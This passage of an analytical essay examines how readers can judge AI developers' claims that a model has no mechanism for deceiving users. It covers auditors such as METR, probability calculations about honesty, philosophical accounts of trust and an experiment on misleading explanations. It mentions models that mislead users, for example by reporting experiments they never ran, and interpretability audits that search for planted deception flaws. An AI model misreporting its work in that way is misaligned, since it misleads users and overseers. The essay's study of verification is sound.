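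Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly, though in several cases the company had little choice for other reasons. Such costs are some evidence about motives, because a company that cared only about revenue would have avoided them. They are weaker evidence that a particular statement is true. A company could sincerely give up sales to prevent biological attacks and still describe its monitoring too favourably, perhaps because it believes its success is good for the world. Readers who trusted Anthropic because of its commitment to stop, which it later abandoned, were relying on a rule that it could rewrite.

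An auditor's reputation may be more dependable than a developer's. An auditor mainly offers accuracy, so a single exposed cover-up could end its usefulness, while a developer would still have a model to sell. This assumes that the people who choose auditors want accurate ones, which was not the case in Gujarat, where an auditor known for honesty would have lost business.

### Whether auditors only move the problem

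Readers who cannot check the developer usually cannot check the auditor either. An old objection about testimony seems to apply here. If Bill vouches for Alice and Carly vouches for Bill, there is still nobody to vouch for Carly.

Relying on an auditor moves the problem of trust to the auditor, but this still helps if the auditor has less reason to lie than the developer. Suppose an auditor uses the same tools as the developer in the earlier calculation, but the reader thinks it 90% likely to be honest instead of 50%. If the auditor reports finding no mechanism for deception, the reader's confidence in the model should rise from 0.5 to 0.72. The same report from the developer justified only 0.60. Complete certainty that the auditor is honest would justify just 0.76, so the reader now has more to gain from better tools than from a more honest auditor.

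Cotra's proposal would make the auditor easier to judge. If an evaluator publishes its evidence and methods, outside scientists still have to trust that it isn't lying outright, but they can check its conclusions themselves. Over time, they will learn which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they examine. Carly then no longer needs anyone to vouch for her reasoning. Redactions bring that need back, as in November, when readers learned what METR had concluded from evidence that most of them will never see.

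A second auditor could help with that without making the evidence public. The Gujarat trial did not need proof that the technicians who repeated the measurements were honest, because auditors could not predict which readings would be repeated and had no hold over the technicians. If two evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of being unduly influenced by the developer, there is a 4% chance that both are. If they share funders, friends and an office, the figure could be nearer 20%, so Gyges's complaints would matter even if METR were one of several auditors. Anthropic could keep its secrets from competitors and still let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, read the redacted material and publish whether it agrees with METR.

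## From a believed report to trust in its source

Suppose a second evaluator agrees. Two teams with separate funders have now searched the model in the example, using tools that find most planted flaws, and neither has found a mechanism for deceiving users. A reader could reasonably believe the developer's announcement. Trusting the model or the developer would require further inferences, and the evidence for the announcement supports some of them better than others.

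### How far a confirmed finding reaches

The finding concerns one kind of mechanism, but a customer wants to know how the model generally behaves. A model without that mechanism can still mislead people, for example by losing track of what it did and reporting an experiment it never ran. To learn how the model behaves, evaluators have to examine its behavior directly. If they read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing misleading, they can be 95% confident that the model misleads users in no more than about 1% of such conversations.

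That figure covers only conversations like the ones in the sample, so it gives no assurance about a model left alone for a month with access to a company's accounts. To extend the result to unfamiliar situations, a reader needs some reason to think that the same internal processes operate there, and interpretability might provide one. Researchers could identify components that keep the model's ordinary answers honest, confirm their role by suppressing them, and then check that they stay active in deliberately strange situations. Without such evidence, somebody has to monitor the model after its release.

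Each later version needs its own checks, because further training can change what a model does. A published fingerprint of the weights would show that the model had changed, but not whether the change mattered. Suppose a reader is certain of the original finding and thinks there is a 90% chance that it extends to the model's general conduct. If it does, they think there is a 90% chance that it also extends to unfamiliar situations, and if so, a 90% chance that it extends to the next version. They should then be only about 73% confident that the next version will behave honestly in unfamiliar situations.

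Confirming a developer's good news does surprisingly little to make its other claims more credible. In the earlier calculation, a favourable announcement lowered the probability that the developer was honest from 0.5 to 0.40. If outside checks then prove that the model is safe, the probability returns only to 0.5, because a dishonest developer with a safe model would have made the same announcement. If the checks prove the model unsafe, the probability falls to 0.24.

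A confirmed report is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest developer would probably have written a different one. Suppose an honest developer's predictions are all true, while a dishonest developer makes a tenth of its predictions false when it expects nobody to check. If a developer passed 44 random checks, the probability that it is honest would rise from 0.5 to 0.99. But if a dishonest developer would have known the checks were coming and kept its predictions accurate, the probability would stay at 0.5. The reader would have learned that the developer's checked claims are true, which is no reason to believe its claims about things nobody can check.

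### Goodwill and self-interest

Some philosophers doubt that even excellent evidence of this kind would produce trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. On this account, when you trust someone, you accept that they could harm you but don't expect them to, because you count on their goodwill. After somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there and rely on new security guards to deter poisoners. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on his goodwill. By the same reasoning, a reader who believes a developer because it has too much to lose by lying is relying on the penalties for lying, not on the developer's goodwill.

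The difference matters in practice because trusted people usually have some discretion. Baier discusses a husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife, then concludes that she does as he wishes only because she fears punishment. Baier writes that a sensible husband would then reduce her discretion to almost nothing, since she could use it to work against him. A regulator that relies only on penalties should likewise dictate which tests a developer runs and how it reports them. If the regulator had good reason to count on the developer's goodwill, it could let the developer's researchers decide what to investigate. This would be an advantage in interpretability, where nobody can yet write a complete list of the right tests.

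Baier also proposed testing whether a trusting relationship is morally decent by asking if it would survive each side knowing what the other relies on. A developer that learned customers believed its reports because they couldn't follow the technical details might exploit their ignorance, whereas learning that they counted on its researchers' professional pride might strengthen that pride. Reliance on fear usually fails the test, but Baier allowed it a proper role in some cases, such as trusting people not to commit crimes openly. She warned that trust "may not endure inspection of its roots", and thought it might be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists. A suspected developer meets that condition, and there is little trust for the inspection to damage.

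The political scientist Russell Hardin's account of trust suits companies better. In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he explained trust as a judgement that the other person has their own reason to look after your interests, because they want the relationship to continue. On this view, verification can create trust. If customers would leave a developer that they caught lying, checks that make lies easier to catch also give the developer more reason to consider its customers' interests. The argument does not extend to everyone a model might harm, because the developer has no relationship to lose with someone who has never bought anything from it.

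Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, added that whether people can reasonably trust depends on what they know, including what they have learned from experience. Two customers could therefore read the same system card and reasonably reach different conclusions if a software company had once cheated one of them. The cheated customer may also miss out on dealings that would have benefited both sides.

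Dormandy objects that accounts based on self-interest describe reliance rather than trust. When a buyer and a seller turn up to sign a contract for a house, they feel relief more than gratitude. If the buyer pulls out at the last minute, the seller may be annoyed but has not been betrayed. Hardin's account allows that one party may care about the other, but then the care explains the sense of betrayal rather than the self-interest.

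### The wrong kind of reason

A government might urge people to trust AI developers because distrust would delay useful medicines. Hieronymi (2008) argues in *The Reasons of Trust* that nobody can fully trust for a reason like this. Reasons for trusting people to do something must bear on whether they are trustworthy in that matter, and the usefulness of trusting them has no bearing on that.

Hieronymi was answering the philosopher Richard Holton, who thought that people can decide to trust without believing. Holton's example was a drama exercise in which someone closes their eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. A person who doubts that the others will catch them might still decide to fall, for the good of the group. Hieronymi agrees that this is possible but considers it less than full trust, and points out that the same decision is impossible when someone asks to be believed.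 If a friend accused of a serious mistake says she is innocent, you can decide to treat her as innocent for the sake of the friendship, but you cannot decide to believe her for that reason. Similarly, the promise of new medicines could be a reason to allow a model's release, but not to believe that the model has no mechanism for deception.

Not everyone accepts that full trust requires belief. In Dormandy's example, you are dangling from a cliff with only a bitter enemy in reach. You might desperately trust the enemy to pull you up while thinking she will probably let you fall, and Dormandy does not think such cases are easy to dismiss. But even if this is trust, it does not help a reader judge whether a report is true.

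Checks and track records bear on whether a report is true, so they are the right kind of reason for believing it. But Hieronymi holds that someone who believes a speaker only after calculating how reliable she is treats her "like a good thermometer", an image borrowed from Moran. If the speaker turned out to be wrong, the hearer would be disappointed but not betrayed. Hieronymi says that trusting someone's word involves thinking that she has good judgement and good will. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that it also involves accepting the speaker's assurance and holding her responsible for it. A reader who has checked everything in a report can have good grounds for believing it without taking any of these attitudes towards its source.

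### Why openness may not help

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC lectures, O'Neill (2002) agrees that "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." But she thinks no guarantee is ever complete, since auditors and police officers must themselves be trustworthy. Verification therefore reduces the need for trust but never eliminates it.

O'Neill was much more doubtful about transparency. British institutions had published more and more about themselves, yet people reported trusting them less. She argued that deception damages trust, but secrecy often does not. Families keep secrets from outsiders, and patients confide in doctors because the doctors will not repeat what they hear. Publishing more can even encourage dishonesty, because people who know their reports will be public may leave out sensitive matters or write blandly.

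The British experience is weak evidence for this argument. Trust might have fallen further if institutions had published less. O'Neill herself doubted that it had fallen at all, because people who told pollsters they distrusted hospital consultants were still cross when their operations were delayed. Her advice on how to place trust well is more persuasive. People do so when they can trace a claim to a particular source, question that source and see how its answers hold up. Few readers can do this with a 200-page system card, though METR came closer with its checklist of questions for Anthropic.

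Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks that O'Neill underestimated the harm. She feared that experts would invent reasons for the public while acting as before. Nguyen argues that they may also change what they do, limiting themselves to actions that outsiders can understand. One of Nguyen's examples is Charity Navigator, which for much of its existence rated charities largely by how little they spent on running costs. This measure looks sensible to donors, but charities competing for a good rating cut staff and facilities so far that the charities became less effective. Interpretability researchers could come under similar pressure. If the public judged each developer by the share of a model's features it had labelled, a team could improve its score by using crude labels and ignoring an odd pattern it could not yet explain.

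The problem is worst where outsiders cannot recognise success. Anyone can see whether a bridge stands up, so bridge-building has what Nguyen calls a litmus test. In other fields, outsiders choose the wrong test. People who don't climb are impressed by leaps across overhanging rock, but many of the hardest climbs are less steep and require small, delicate movements. Planted flaws may be the nearest thing to a litmus test for interpretability, but METR complained that one of them was too easy to trigger, much as a climber might complain that a route that impresses spectators is too easy.

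Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency, which also exposes bias and corruption. The case for it is strongest when the people under scrutiny are likely to be corrupt or biased and those watching them are careful and well-intentioned. The public has more reason to demand openness from a developer with billions of dollars at stake than from a community arts group. Nguyen's argument should therefore influence which disclosures people demand from developers, but it is a poor excuse for withholding them.

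Handing the scrutiny to expert regulators avoids distorting the work, but the public then has to decide whether to trust the regulators. Nguyen's best hope for solving this problem is an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. People can trust engineers because bridges stand up. Engineers can judge the materials scientists whose results they use, and materials scientists can judge physicists. A similar chain might start with programmers who repair faults that any user can see, and who find that an interpretability team's diagnoses help them do it.

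### Whether the public needs trust at all

A reader might reply that goodwill does not matter here. People who drink tap water want it to be clean, and need not care how the water company feels about them. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley accepts that people would rather work for a trustworthy company or go to a trustworthy hospital, but argues that the distinction between being trustworthy and merely reliable matters less for organisations than for individuals. If Hawley is right, the public can settle for verified good conduct.

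*Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) defends the idea of trust in groups against this scepticism by appealing to commitments. A company can break a commitment, which is different from failing to behave as someone predicted. For example, people who had counted on Anthropic's commitment to stop could reasonably feel let down when the company abandoned it, while someone who had merely forecast the company's behaviour would only have had to revise the forecast.

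A reader deciding whether to believe a report needs the forecast more than the right to feel betrayed. The reply therefore works for anything that someone can keep checking, such as whether a company sells the model it tested. It is less convincing for decisions that nobody can specify in advance, such as whether an employee investigates something alarming that no evaluator has asked about. For such decisions, outsiders depend on the motives of the people at the company, whether or not they call this trust.

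Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, define trust more simply, as relying on something with little or no monitoring. Someone who is still checking does not yet trust, but the results of the checks can justify trusting later. For example, a doctor might compare an AI system's diagnoses with her own for several months and then compare fewer of them. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations would add to the doctor's justified trust in the system, but they think explanations might help patients trust the doctor and the system as a pair. The apparent paradox is that patients can trust medical AI only if they trust doctors not to trust it completely. Similarly, the public might have better grounds for trusting a developer and an evaluator together than for trusting either alone, provided that the evaluator keeps checking.

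### What causes trust and what justifies it

Ferrario and Loi argue that an explanation fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that a system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor the system less. An explanation can easily make people less watchful without justifying that belief.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, demonstrated this with a deliberately unfair model. Using no other information, it predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. In data on 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everybody would pass.

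The researchers recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to three groups, which had 28, 27 and 28 people after excluding those who failed an attention check. Each participant judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. The first group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a few facts about where the model came from. The second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but none of the additions helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

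The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Its average score on a trust questionnaire was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the first group. Twelve of the 28 people with the least information raised concerns about race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly worked out what the model was using, and none got it completely right.

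This was a small experiment with one invented model. Ratings of racial fairness differed significantly between the groups, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of more information from the effect of selection, because the researchers chose material that would hide the unfairness. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which would have shown every Black man failing. A developer that chooses what goes into a launch document likewise controls both how much information readers get and which information they see.

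Explanations may not need relevant content to persuade people. Correll and colleagues cite earlier work on "placebic" explanations, which look informative but contain no useful information, and on a halo effect, in which people assume that a model is as good as its explanation. They also cite evidence that self-described AI experts habitually misread explanations, so expertise is only a partial defence. Interpretability may pose a similar danger, given the audit reports that cited shuffled evidence from inside a model.

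Other explanations give people good reasons to withhold trust. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers that rely on a watermark that happens to appear in one type of picture. Such a classifier scores well on similar pictures but fails on those without the watermark. Ordinary tests can easily miss this fault, but an explanation that highlights the watermark exposes it. An earlier system, EluciDebug, showed people how much each word influenced the sorting of their emails and let them adjust that word's weight. They understood the system better and adapted it to their needs more quickly.

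These explanations showed what the model was using, which the bar exam explanations left out. A list of the features that influenced the bar exam model's prediction would have contained only race and gender, and a participant with access to the model could have confirmed this by changing a candidate's race and running it again. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, would ask for an explanation of why a decision is correct. This would also have exposed the model, since nobody could justify expecting a Black man with excellent grades to fail because of his race and gender.

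Correll and colleagues tested only an unfair model, so their results do not show whether the same information would have raised trust more in a fair one. A better test would include both. Ferrario and Loi discuss a proposal by Jacovi and colleagues that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people trust it. Before publishing a system card, a developer could run such a test by giving readers reports in the same format about models with and without planted flaws, and asking which models they would use. If readers were equally willing to use both, the format would be giving them confidence without helping them decide which models to trust.
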